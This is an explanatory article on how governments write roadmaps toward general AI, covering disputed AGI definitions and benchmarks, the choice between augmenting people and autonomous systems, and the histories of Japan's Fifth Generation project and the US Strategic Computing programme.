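# National roadmaps for artificial general intelligence and its short-term prospects

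## What a roadmap for general AI is, and what it can promise

A national AI roadmap is a public plan in which a government names research directions and attaches goals, dates or money to them. Japan began a ten-year programme of this kind in 1982, and the United States began a military one in 1983. Many governments now have such plans, and a few name artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI). The term loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. South Korea's plan also names superintelligence, which means AI that exceeds the best human experts at virtually all of those tasks.

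### One target with several meanings

No generally accepted test for AGI exists, and a South Korean ministry has remarked that there is no agreed definition either. In September 2026, after the American company OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought so too. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither of them named a definition or a test.

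There are many definitions of AGI. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests for AI, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. The paper tests for this in ten domains taken from a standard psychological model of human abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed. Each domain counts for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

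GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, counts as general AI under one definition but not another. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that year that general AI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that this reasoning treats generality and level of ability as separate scales, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early chatbot was general but not very good. GPT-4 meets this definition. On the ten-domain test, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%, with both models getting zero for storing new long-term memories.

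GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger system, has not ended the argument. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers the model's results on a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. In the best-known setup, which lets the model keep its own hidden reasoning between moves, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI because the games are small, closed worlds with fixed rules. The research group Epoch AI gave Astra tasks from its own office, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65%, level with the other leading model tested. One office is a small sample of "most economically valuable work", but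 nobody has measured all of that work, which makes the definition hard to use in a plan.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes that last complaint forcefully and adds others. It argues that "as general as a human" contradicts itself because human thinking is not general. That point matters little to a ministry. A more practical objection is that definitions confined to "cognitive tasks" leave out physical ones like walking. A country that wants robots to care for its old people could reach AGI by the well-educated-adult standard and still have no robot that can help someone out of bed.

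Even the most exact of these definitions is incomplete. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the psychological approach highly for stating precisely whom the machine has to match, but finds that the definition leaves unclear whether answering when prompted is enough. This matters to anyone planning for an AI that runs a laboratory unprompted.

Some researchers no longer treat general AI as a single threshold. In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed levels that rate how well a system performs separately from how many things it can do, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on that scheme. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, says that "emerging AGI" exists by this scale but "competent AGI" does not. ETRI, a South Korean research institute, also describes general AI as arriving in stages, as separate abilities come together and find uses. In *From AGI to ASI*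 (2026), Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues look beyond human level and argue that if progress keeps accelerating, there might be no single great step when AGI appears. Their standard for superintelligence is outperforming large organisations of people, which is harder than outperforming the best individual expert.

A bare promise of "AGI by such a year" is therefore close to useless as a target. If a government had promised AGI for 2026, its ministers could now cite Huang's word to claim success, its critics could cite Epoch's marks to deny it, and neither side would be misreading the plan.

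### From an expert panel to a budget

Governments do not know which research will lead to general AI, so they ask people who might know. Typically a ministry convenes a panel, the panel draws up a list of topics, and a legislature or finance ministry decides how much money to give it. Programme managers then spend the money. They choose the teams, write the contracts and can stop a project that is not making progress. After a few years reviewers renew the work, cut it or rewrite its goals, which is one reason a programme's final report may use different targets from the ones it began with.

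The start of this process is visible in American law. The U.S. Congress (2025), in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, part of the annual defence act, told the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Its named members are senior officers and defence officials, with room for representatives of innovation centres. Congress handed them a list of technologies that could lead to AGI:

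- current and emerging models, including frontier models (the most capable of their day) and world models, which predict how an environment will change
- algorithms for agents, meaning AI that plans and takes a series of actions
- neuromorphic computing, which borrows its design from nerve cells
- cognitive science applied to AI
- new chip designs, and the infrastructure to run AI at scale

The committee must also estimate the money, staff and infrastructure required and propose measurable goals. It meets at least every three months, and its findings are due in Congress by 31 January 2027.

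A list that broad rules out almost nothing. The choice of priorities comes later, when somebody has to fund one item at the expense of another. The act also doesn't define the AGI that the committee is supposed to be looking for, although an earlier draft had described it as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*).

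The omission matters because a definition settles some of what the panel has to decide. ETRI divides general AI into perception, reasoning, memory and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), which already outlines a research programme. A planner who trusted the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues would fund long-term memory first. One who adopted OpenAI's definition would have to favour systems that work alone, because it includes the words "highly autonomous".

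### Six kinds of target

Most plans combine very different kinds of goals rather than relying only on a date for AGI, and some of those goals have little to do with whether machines become more intelligent.

| Kind of target | Example | Does success show progress in AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A capability | US Strategic Computing programme, 1983: a vehicle that drives itself across country | Yes, if the plan fixes the conditions |
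| A measured performance | Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982: a computer that makes at least 100 million logical inferences a second | Yes, but only in what the test measures |
| A rank among nations | China's plan of 2017: the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | No |
| The value of an industry | The same Chinese plan: a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | No |
| A rate of adoption | China's "AI Plus" policy, 2025: over 90% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2030 | Indirectly at best |
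| An institution founded by a date | US defence act, 2025: a steering committee by 1 April 2026 | No |

A country can rise in the ranking because its rivals do worse, or fall during a decade when AI improves everywhere. The value of an industry depends on prices and on which firms the statisticians count. Adoption is slightly better evidence of capability, since people tend to drop tools that do not work, but a high rate may only mean that more offices are using last year's software. Plans may contain so many institutions because a ministry can create an institution by decree, but not a capability.

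The two kinds of target that can show progress need careful wording, because a model's score can depend on how it is tested. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the testers used an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning and compressed long conversations. A plan that promised "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would need to name the setup, because Astra passed that mark only with the adapter.

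Benchmarks also become outdated. Frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and by September ARC Prize was already considering what its next generation of tests should measure. If a government ties a ten-year goal to one benchmark, the benchmark will probably be outdated before the ten years are up. A goal that describes a capability, such as a vehicle that can cross open country, stays useful longer, though people will disagree about how rough the terrain must be.

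### Who decides and who acts

Plans also differ in whether they want AI to augment the people already doing a job or to work autonomously. AI that augments people leaves them to decide or act, and helps them do so better or faster. An autonomous system carries out the whole task without human involvement.

Medical scans can be read with varying degrees of automation. With none, a radiologist studies every image, writes the report and recommends treatment. Software can help by circling suspicious patches, while the radiologist still decides about every patient. It can also read each scan separately, with a second look wherever it and the radiologist disagree. Its reading can then change the outcome, but a person makes the final decision. If a hospital lets the software clear the scans it rates as normal, the radiologist sees only the rest, and the software alone decides about the cleared patients.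 With full automation, the software reads every scan, writes the reports and books the biopsies without anyone checking its work.

The same software, with the same accuracy, could serve at almost every point after the first. The points differ in who sees the scan and whose decision is final. A government can therefore choose between augmentation and autonomy to some degree, through its rules and what it pays for, even when it has no say over how capable the models become.

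The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider set out this distinction in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), before any of the roadmaps existed. In 1957 he had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, which meant finding data, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He acknowledged that this was a sample of one. From it he proposed that people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

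Licklider distinguished this partnership from partial automation. He observed that the operators of some large control systems in the 1950s mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate, and were "there more to help than to be helped". The radiologist who sees only the cases the software could not clear is in a similar position.

Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last forever, because he thought machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. By his reckoning, that left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

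The hedge has proved more accurate than the estimate. In 1983 the Pentagon was only starting a programme to build machines of roughly the kind the study group had in mind. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Epoch AI tested six recent models on its office tasks in November 2026 and none met the standard it sets for employees, so by that measure at least, Licklider's interim has not ended.

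Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, named the human side of the division "augmentation". In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the Air Force's research office, Engelbart (1962) defined the aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. In a shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he counted quicker and better understanding as gains. Both are properties of the person using the machine, so testing whether augmentation works requires comparing people who have the tool with people who lack it. A benchmark that tests the model by itself cannot measure that difference, so if a plan's only technical targets are such benchmarks, meeting them will not show whether the plan has helped anyone.

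In 1962 Licklider became a programme manager at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which gave him money to spend on the idea. He funded interactive computing, including Engelbart's work. The agency later ran the American programme of 1983, much of which went into developing machines that act alone.

Anyone judging that programme or its successors can start by asking what the government promised, by what year, and what actually happened. They can also ask which research got priority, and whether it was meant to help people with a task or to take the task over. For the two programmes of the 1980s, the full outcome is known.

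## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1982 to 1992

In April 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build a fifth generation of computers. The industry had defined earlier generations by their components, from vacuum tubes through transistors to chips. MITI defined the fifth by its intended abilities, which were to store knowledge, reason from it and communicate with people through speech, writing and pictures.

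National pride was part of the motive. When the project ended, Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist who had worked with it, recalled in *Report* (1992) that he had expected it to refute the charge that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad. There was a commercial reason too. In the 1984 survey *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, Gaines argued that factories would soon make more chips than offices and laboratories could absorb, so the industry needed computers that ordinary people would buy. Written Japanese made that harder, because it uses some 3,500 characters and nobody had designed a keyboard for them that suited routine work.

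MITI prepared the plan through a committee and its subcommittees, much as governments still do. They held well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981, according to Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, which reprints an overview by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's leaders. In 1982 MITI and the computer makers founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to run the work. The companies lent it researchers, about 40 at first and 90 by the tenth year.

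### The promises of 1981

The committee presented its plan at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Its chairman, Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo, wrote in the conference volume, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, that "intelligence will be greatly improved to match that of a human being". The detailed targets were humbler. Gaines counted some 27 projects, most of them with figures attached, including these:

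| Project | Earlier step | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | none given | 100,000-word vocabulary, 90% accuracy, at most 30% of the cost of human translation |
| Answering questions | 2,000 words and 1,000 rules within five years | 5,000 words and 10,000 rules |
| Typewriter that takes dictation | a few hundred words | 10,000 words, with errors corrected from the meaning |
| Picture store | 10,000 items | 100,000 items, each retrievable within 0.1 seconds |
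| Playing Go | amateur subgrade 10 | amateur grade 1 |
| Parallel logic machine | none given | 50 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second |
| Data flow machine | 100 processors | 1,000 to 10,000 processors |

The committee set a goal of about a thousand processors and 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second for the prototype that would combine the project's work.

Gaines thought several of the application targets were "not very demanding". American military research had already produced systems in 1976 that recognized connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and less than 10% error, so the target of 10,000 words looked achievable with steady work. Expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, also seemed well advanced. MYCIN, which diagnosed infections, used about 400 rules, and a program for configuring computers used some 2,500.

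Most of these systems would have left a person in charge. The translation system was to leave the last 10% to human translators, and the early question-answering system relied on its user to clarify ambiguous wording. But a 70% cut in the cost of translation would almost certainly have come from reducing translators' hours.

The schedule allowed three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for the full prototype. MITI later added an eleventh year to evaluate and improve the prototype. Spending was about 8 billion yen in the first stage, 22 billion in the second and just under 25 billion in the third. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million. At 1983 exchange rates, that was roughly half the $450 million commitment reported in Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent"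 machines* (1983). The two dollar figures are close only because the yen rose so much in the meantime.

### How a logic program draws an inference

ICOT staked the project on logic programming. In an ordinary program the programmer lists instructions in the order in which the computer should carry them out. In a logic program the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the system looks for a proof of whatever the user asks. The best-known language of this kind is Prolog, which dates from the early 1970s. Here is a complete Prolog program:

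```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yuki).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines state that Hana is a parent of Ken and Ken is a parent of Yuki. The third is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and that Y is a parent of Z. A user can ask who Hana's grandchild is by typing `grandparent(hana, W)`.

1. The question fits the left side of the rule, with Hana as X and the unknown W as Z. The system replaces the question with the rule's two conditions: Hana is a parent of some Y, and Y is a parent of W.
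2. The first fact satisfies the first condition if Y is Ken.
3. The other condition now amounts to "Ken is a parent of W". The second fact satisfies it if W is Yuki, which is the answer.

Each of these steps is one logical inference, so the answer took three. Logical inferences per second (LIPS) measures how fast a machine performs them. One inference is a tiny operation, comparable to calling a procedure in an ordinary programming language. LIPS doesn't measure the quality of the rules, so a machine can score highly while applying bad ones.

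Prolog can also backtrack when a choice fails. If the program began with the extra fact that Hana is a parent of Mio, the system would try Mio first, find that she has no children, then go back and try Ken. The programmer does not have to write this search. Expert systems consisted of rules, so a language that ran rules directly and handled the search was attractive to people who wanted machines to reason.

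Logic also seemed to suit parallel hardware, in which many processors work at once. Because a logic program does not have to fix the order of the work, a machine could in principle divide it among processors. Ueda (1989), in *Parallelism in Logic Programming*, notes that researchers had pointed to this affinity since the field's early days. Alternatives are easy to divide because one processor can follow up Mio while another follows up Ken, and neither needs the other's results. Gaines pointed out that conditions that must hold together are harder. If one processor looks for Hana's children while another looks for anybody who has a child, both must arrive at the same Y, but working independently they may find different people.

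### KL1 and the parallel inference machines

ICOT began with Prolog but soon found that the language had no way to describe many activities that run at once and communicate. Furukawa called this lack of concurrency a serious problem. In 1983 a task group drew up requirements for a new "kernel language", KL1, as the basis for both the hardware and the software. Kazunori Ueda, who went on to design its core, tells the story in a 2018 lecture, *言語をつくる* ("Making Languages"). Shapiro read the draft and objected, "Too many good features." The group then looked for the smallest set of features that would turn logic programming into a language for concurrent work. Ueda arrived at Guarded Horn Clauses in December 1984. The prototype took a day and a half to write, and ICOT adopted the design early the next year.

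In this language, each rule starts with a guard, a test that must succeed before the rest of the rule can run. A process waits for the data the test needs. Once a guard succeeds, the system commits to that rule and permanently discards the alternatives. Processors therefore never have to undo one another's tentative choices, and programmers could write an entire operating system in the language.

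ICOT gave up Prolog's automatic search to make the parallelism work. In the family example, a program that had committed to Mio could not go back and try Ken, so it would fail. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) takes the word "kernel" as a sign that the designers hoped to restore the search later, but KL1's basic design never changed, and anyone who wanted a search had to program it. ICOT had chosen logic partly because it offered reasoning and parallelism together, and the search was part of that built-in reasoning.

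The hardware got faster at every stage. Ueda's lecture gives these speeds:

| Machine | Date | Processors | Inferences per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-I | December 1983 | 1 | 35,000 |
| PSI-II | December 1986 | 1 | 330,000 |
| Multi-PSI | March 1988 | 64 | 5 million |
| PIM/m | 1992 | 256 | 200 million |

The Multi-PSI joined 64 PSI-II machines in a grid. Multiplying one machine's speed by 64 gives 21 million inferences a second, but the grid reached only 5 million. The comparison is a little unfair, since the single machine ran an older sequential language and the grid ran KL1, but it gives an idea of how much speed was lost in the move to parallel processing.

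The hardest test of the parallel machines was MGTP, a program that searches for mathematical proofs. Its search branches unpredictably, so the system had to assign work to processors as branches appeared. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*, reports that MGTP's speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, and that the program settled open problems about quasigroups, a type of algebraic structure. The proofs of open problems are solid evidence, even though Uchida was a manager at ICOT and had an interest in the project's success.

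### Results, target by target

The project met its speed target. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993), an American evaluation, reported 150 million inferences a second, and Ueda reported 200 million. Both figures are within the planned range, near the bottom.

The project seems to have fallen short of its target for the number of processors. The committee had asked for a thousand in one prototype system. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* describes five models of parallel inference machine and gives 512 processors for the PIM/p and 256 for the PIM/m. Uchida writes of "about 1000 element processors", but that figure seems to count several machines together.

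ICOT also delivered the language and the operating system, and built applications on them. Helic-II, for example, took the facts of a legal case and used past cases and the penal code to work out the possible judgments. Other programs compared protein sequences or managed complicated databases. Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that all of them remained demonstrations that nobody put to regular use.

By the end of the project, the abilities that had caught the public's attention were mostly no longer mentioned. Furukawa's closing overview mentions DUALS, an experimental program for understanding language, but gives no vocabulary size or accuracy to compare with the plan. Neither Furukawa nor Uchida reports results for the dictation typewriter, for translation at 90% accuracy or for Go. In 1983 the logician J. A. Robinson, whose work underlies Prolog, apologised to a Japanese audience for speaking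 English and added that perhaps a Fifth Generation computer would help next time (Robinson, 1983, in *Logic Programming*). He is listed as a participant in the project's evaluation workshop in June 1992. The workshop programme, ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992), includes "consecutive interpretation between Japanese and English", evidently by human interpreters.

### How the goal narrowed

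ICOT dropped translation and speech as goals more than it failed at them. By 1984 Gaines had noticed that although the plan was presented from the top down, starting with society's needs, it was in practice growing from the bottom up, around logic machines. By 1992 ICOT's *Aim of the Project* described the goal as technology "combining knowledge processing with parallel processing using logic programming" and did not mention language, speech or vision. *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda, 2018) describes the technical goal as "Parallel Inference technologies".

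How much of this was a retreat is debatable. Furukawa, looking back, listed the committee's original goals as a set of technologies and a fast prototype, and did not mention translation. Gaines thought the planned applications were best regarded as test cases for the underlying technology. An engineer at ICOT could honestly believe that the project had done what it promised, while a newspaper reader who remembered talk of machines as intelligent as people could just as honestly disagree. Even so, the narrowing changed what counted as success, because inference speed had started as a means of building machines that understood people and ended as the project's main result.

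### Failure or success

The first formal assessments came mostly from scientists friendly to the project. ICOT invited foreign scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged this ten-year project" to the 1992 workshop, partly to thank them, so their criticism deserves more weight than their praise. Shapiro considered the technological goals reached. But he and others had also hoped to see the superiority of logic programming "demonstrated beyond doubt" and commercial products on the way, and neither had happened. He blamed the artificial setting, in which ICOT's researchers had built the applications themselves, and thought people who needed such programs should build them. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, said that the results surpassed expectations for the time and staff available, but they considered the project unfinished and urged ICOT to move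 its software to ordinary computers.

That last piece of advice mattered because nearly all of the major software ran only on ICOT's own machines. MITI's assessment committee also rated the research highly but found it too far from the market for companies to sell within a few years. The ministry paid for a two-year follow-on project to translate KL1 programs into C, which ordinary computers could run. The translator worked well. By Uchida's account, one workstation processor from the American firm DEC ran KL1 at 3.7 million inferences a second. Each processor in the PIM/m, custom-built to run KL1, had reached about 780,000. Within about a year of the PIM/m's completion, an off-the-shelf chip was running KL1 nearly five times as fast as one of the machine's own processors.

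According to Feigenbaum and Shrobe, Japan's computer makers lost interest because the project lacked applications that customers found effective and relied on a programming language outside the mainstream. Edward Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems who in 1983, the year the Pentagon began its own programme, had co-written a book warning Americans that the Japanese project would leave them behind. He also chaired an American panel that visited 19 sites in Japan in March 1992 for the report *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, 1993). He told the Stanford University News Service that the panel had found Japanese companies introducing expert systems "without endless analysis and discussion". One of them, Sekisui, estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year. Japanese firms evidently had plenty of use for software that reasoned from rules, but they did not get it from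 ICOT.

Carl Hewitt goes further in criticizing the language choice. In *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), he quotes Robert Kowalski, a founder of logic programming, who wrote that he had been "delighted" by the project's focus on logic. Kowalski's remark comes from *The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993), a collection of participants' recollections. Hewitt argues that relying entirely on logic was the mistake. He says that ICOT underrated direct message passing, in which independent programs send messages to one another, and that its compilers ran far slower than those for another family of languages. Hewitt had invented a rival approach based on messages, so he was not a neutral critic, but the DEC figures support his claim about speed.

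The case for the project's success rests on the people it trained and the ideas it produced. Uchida counts about 30 researchers who moved from the project to major universities between 1991 and 1993, many of them with doctorates from the work. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits the project with a significant line of research on concurrent logic languages and with expertise in computer architecture and parallel software. That research continues in *GLP* (2026), which presents a new concurrent logic language for AI and cites Shapiro's 1983 ICOT report. These gains are real, but they went to computer science, and any well-funded institute with good staff might have produced some of them. Ueda considers it almost impossible to compare such a project with the alternatives it displaced, and thinks that even 25 years on it was too early to judge its concepts.

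The application targets are easier to judge, because other people have since met them. Machines now translate, take dictation and play Go well beyond the levels in the 1981 plan. They rely mainly on neural networks that learn from data. These networks run on highly parallel chips, as ICOT expected, but the chips do arithmetic rather than the logical inference ICOT had planned for.

The planning process made that error likely. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called drawing up the plan the most valuable part of the project because it gathered the leading experts and built a consensus among them. But the consensus around 1980 favoured rules written by hand. Gaines records that AI researchers had by then turned away from neural networks and learning machines, so a panel that accurately reflected expert opinion was bound to leave them out. A panel of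 dissenters might have chosen better but still had little to show by 1992, because neural networks needed far more data and computing power than anyone then had. Haridi and Sundström objected to fixing a project's length in advance, which they called "extremely counter-creative".

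## The US Strategic Computing programme, 1983 to 1993

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the programme over ten years, more than twice the Japanese total. The goal was "machine intelligence", by which DARPA meant computers that could see, understand speech and reason like human experts.

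DARPA promised three military demonstrations. The Army would get a land vehicle that drove itself, the Air Force an assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a set of battle-management aids for commanders. The vehicle was to act alone and the other two were to help people, so the programme allows a comparison of autonomy and augmentation under one agency and one budget. The comparison is rough because the three tasks were not equally hard.

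The demonstrations were a compromise. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme, traces them to a disagreement between Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director. Kahn wanted to fund chips, computer designs and AI software broadly and follow whatever worked. Cooper had to sell the programme to Congress and the armed services, so he insisted on products they could picture. He also believed that a demanding application would "pull" the research along. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its funding before the book was finished, so it is not an official account. It is also incomplete, because Roland and Shiman never got all the records they asked for.

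### From the demonstrations back to the chips

DARPA's 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, derives its computing requirements from military missions. One of its three demonstrations was an autonomous vehicle that would scout up to 50 km across open country at up to 60 km/h. It would choose a route from a digital map, change it to avoid obstacles, and identify targets on arrival. From this mission, the planners worked out what the software had to do, then how fast a computer had to run it, and finally what kind of computer and chip could reach that speed in the space available. They did the same for the other two demonstrations.

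| Demonstration | Rules in its expert systems | Speed required | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land vehicle | 6,500 | 7,000 rules a second, plus 10 to 100 billion instructions a second for vision | Sets the task |
| Pilot's assistant | Several thousand just to monitor power, electrics and hydraulics | About 100 times faster than existing systems | Flies and fights, and hands over routine chores |
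| Naval battle management | 20,000 | 10 billion instructions a second, plus 1 billion for understanding English | Chooses among options that the system proposes |

Expert systems in 1983 had about 2,000 rules on average and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. The most powerful conventional computers ran 30 to 40 million instructions a second. The vehicle's computers also had to fit into no more than 15 cubic feet, about the size of a refrigerator, and use less than a kilowatt. Only parallel computers built from advanced chips had any chance of meeting such requirements, which is how DARPA justified research on both.

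The planners got the vision figures by scaling up from laboratory experiments. In one, a university robot moving along a corridor stopped after every metre to compute for 15 minutes. To move at walking pace, it would have needed a computer about a thousand times faster. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, or nearly 17 metres a second, would need one about 15,000 times faster. This reasoning holds only if the robot's program already interprets images accurately enough and is merely slow, because a faster computer would not stop it from misidentifying a shadow as the edge of the road.

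The estimates were also less precise than they looked. Elsewhere in the plan, DARPA put the vehicle's long-term vision requirement at 1 trillion operations a second, at least ten times the figure in the table. It called this a millionfold improvement on affordable machines, which ran at just under 100 million operations a second, but the increase was only about 10,000-fold.

The research itself had dated goals, set by US fiscal year:

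| By | Vision | Speech | Understanding English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognise simple terrain and crude objects | 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise | Handle some commands and database queries |
| 1988 | Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, adapting to the speaker, in low noise | Understand paragraph-length intelligence reports on air threats |
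| 1989–90 | Recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | 200 words of connected speech from any speaker, in severe noise | Hold a conversation with a user about a plan |
| 1992–93 | Carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment | Sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, from any speaker, in moderate noise | Analyse streams of text for several users and explain the results |

The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* points out that DARPA chose many of these benchmarks to suit the demonstrations. For example, a pilot needs a system that recognizes a few words in a deafening cockpit, while an admiral's staff needs one that recognizes a large vocabulary in a quieter room. The speech goals were easy to check because they specified vocabulary sizes and conditions. The vision goals were harder to check because they specified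 no error rates and testers could interpret "simple terrain" as they liked.

Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who championed the vehicle, asked experienced vision researchers what timetable was reasonable for it. He thought their answers too cautious and, as he told Roland and Shiman, "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on dates that Kelly still considered too easy and the researchers still considered too hard.

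### The land vehicle, 1984 to 1988

In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta $10.6 million to build the Autonomous Land Vehicle. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Dan Shapiro recalls a last-minute call to help improve a 300-page proposal for the contract. The proposal covered the problem, the company's capabilities and the management plan, but left out the technical approach.

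The machine that Martin built was a white fibreglass box on eight wheels, ten feet high and fourteen long. A video camera on top filmed the road. The software looked for the road's edges, calculated a line of points down the middle and compared it with the lines from earlier images. If the new line looked plausible, the vehicle steered along it. If not, the software could make up a stretch of road from stored data and carry on. Roland and Shiman give these results from the test site near Denver:

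| Date | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Nearly straight paved road; blind driving allowed for up to a quarter of the time | 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds, about 3.5 km/h, with 870 m under visual control |
| November 1985 | Paved road with a sharp curve and a T-junction, where it had to turn round; no blind driving | Passed at a required 3 km/h on the curve and 5 to 10 km/h on the straights, but often behaved erratically |
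| Summer 1987 | Open country, on a route it chose from a digital map | Drove around gullies, bushes, rock outcrops and steep slopes |
| November 1987 | Road with plastic rubbish bins as obstacles | Averaged 14 km/h against a required 10, reached 20, and passed the bins at up to 8 |

In the summer of 1987, the project's vehicle became the first to drive itself cross-country on a route it had planned itself. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) calls the project the next major advance in outdoor autonomous mobility. However, the vehicle's top speed on a road was a third of the 1983 plan's target for cross-country driving.

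Vision was the main difficulty. Low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the tarmac interfered with the camera, as did shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt from other vehicles' wheels. A program that worked one day might fail the next. The first road-following program sometimes calculated that the road folded back underneath itself. The second assumed that the ground was flat, so it failed on hills. The third handled hills but not curves, and the fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Only the last problem, a correct program that needed a faster machine, was of the kind the 1983 plan had provided for.

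The demonstrations did not stimulate the research as Cooper had hoped, partly because of the order in which DARPA signed contracts. The vehicle was supposed to use new vision software and parallel computers, but DARPA signed with Martin before it signed with most of the vision researchers. Some of these researchers got contracts in August 1985, after the first demonstration, and three more got theirs in 1986. DARPA had also added the May 1985 demonstration, six months before the one originally planned as the first. Martin's engineers therefore bought off-the-shelf components and had little time to test risky ideas. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wanted somewhere to test theirs, so DARPA paid them to turn a Chevrolet van into a second self-driving vehicle, Navlab.

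Roland and Shiman conclude that the Martin vehicle "stifled" technology instead of pulling it. That fits the first two years better than the last, because the vehicle had started to pull technology at about the time DARPA lost patience. By 1987 it was carrying a parallel computer that the programme had paid for and image-processing software from Carnegie Mellon, and the cross-country run used planning software from Hughes, another DARPA contractor.

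On 6 November 1987, the day after the successful run around the rubbish bins, a panel of officials and researchers met to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's work but called the programme "too much demo-driven". DARPA abandoned the remaining milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed, at a cost of $3 million to $4 million a year, but few accepted. The Army had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles, and one officer complained that the experimental vehicle was so large, slow and white that it would be an easy target. Although the vehicle had passed its public tests, neither the Army nor researchers wanted it enough to justify the expense, and DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency.

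### The aids for pilots and commanders

The naval work went better. In June 1986 developers installed a system called FRESH at the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet in Pearl Harbor. It monitored the readiness of the fleet's ships and helped the staff decide which to assign where. Officers could question it in ordinary English, using a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. By 1987, according to Roland and Shiman, it took 90 minutes to do work that normally took the staff 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely.

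This is close to the kind of evidence that Engelbart's idea of augmentation requires, but it measures only time, not whether the fleet made better decisions. FRESH was only one of five expert systems planned for the headquarters. Work on the second began in August 1987, nearly a year late, and work on the other three had not started.

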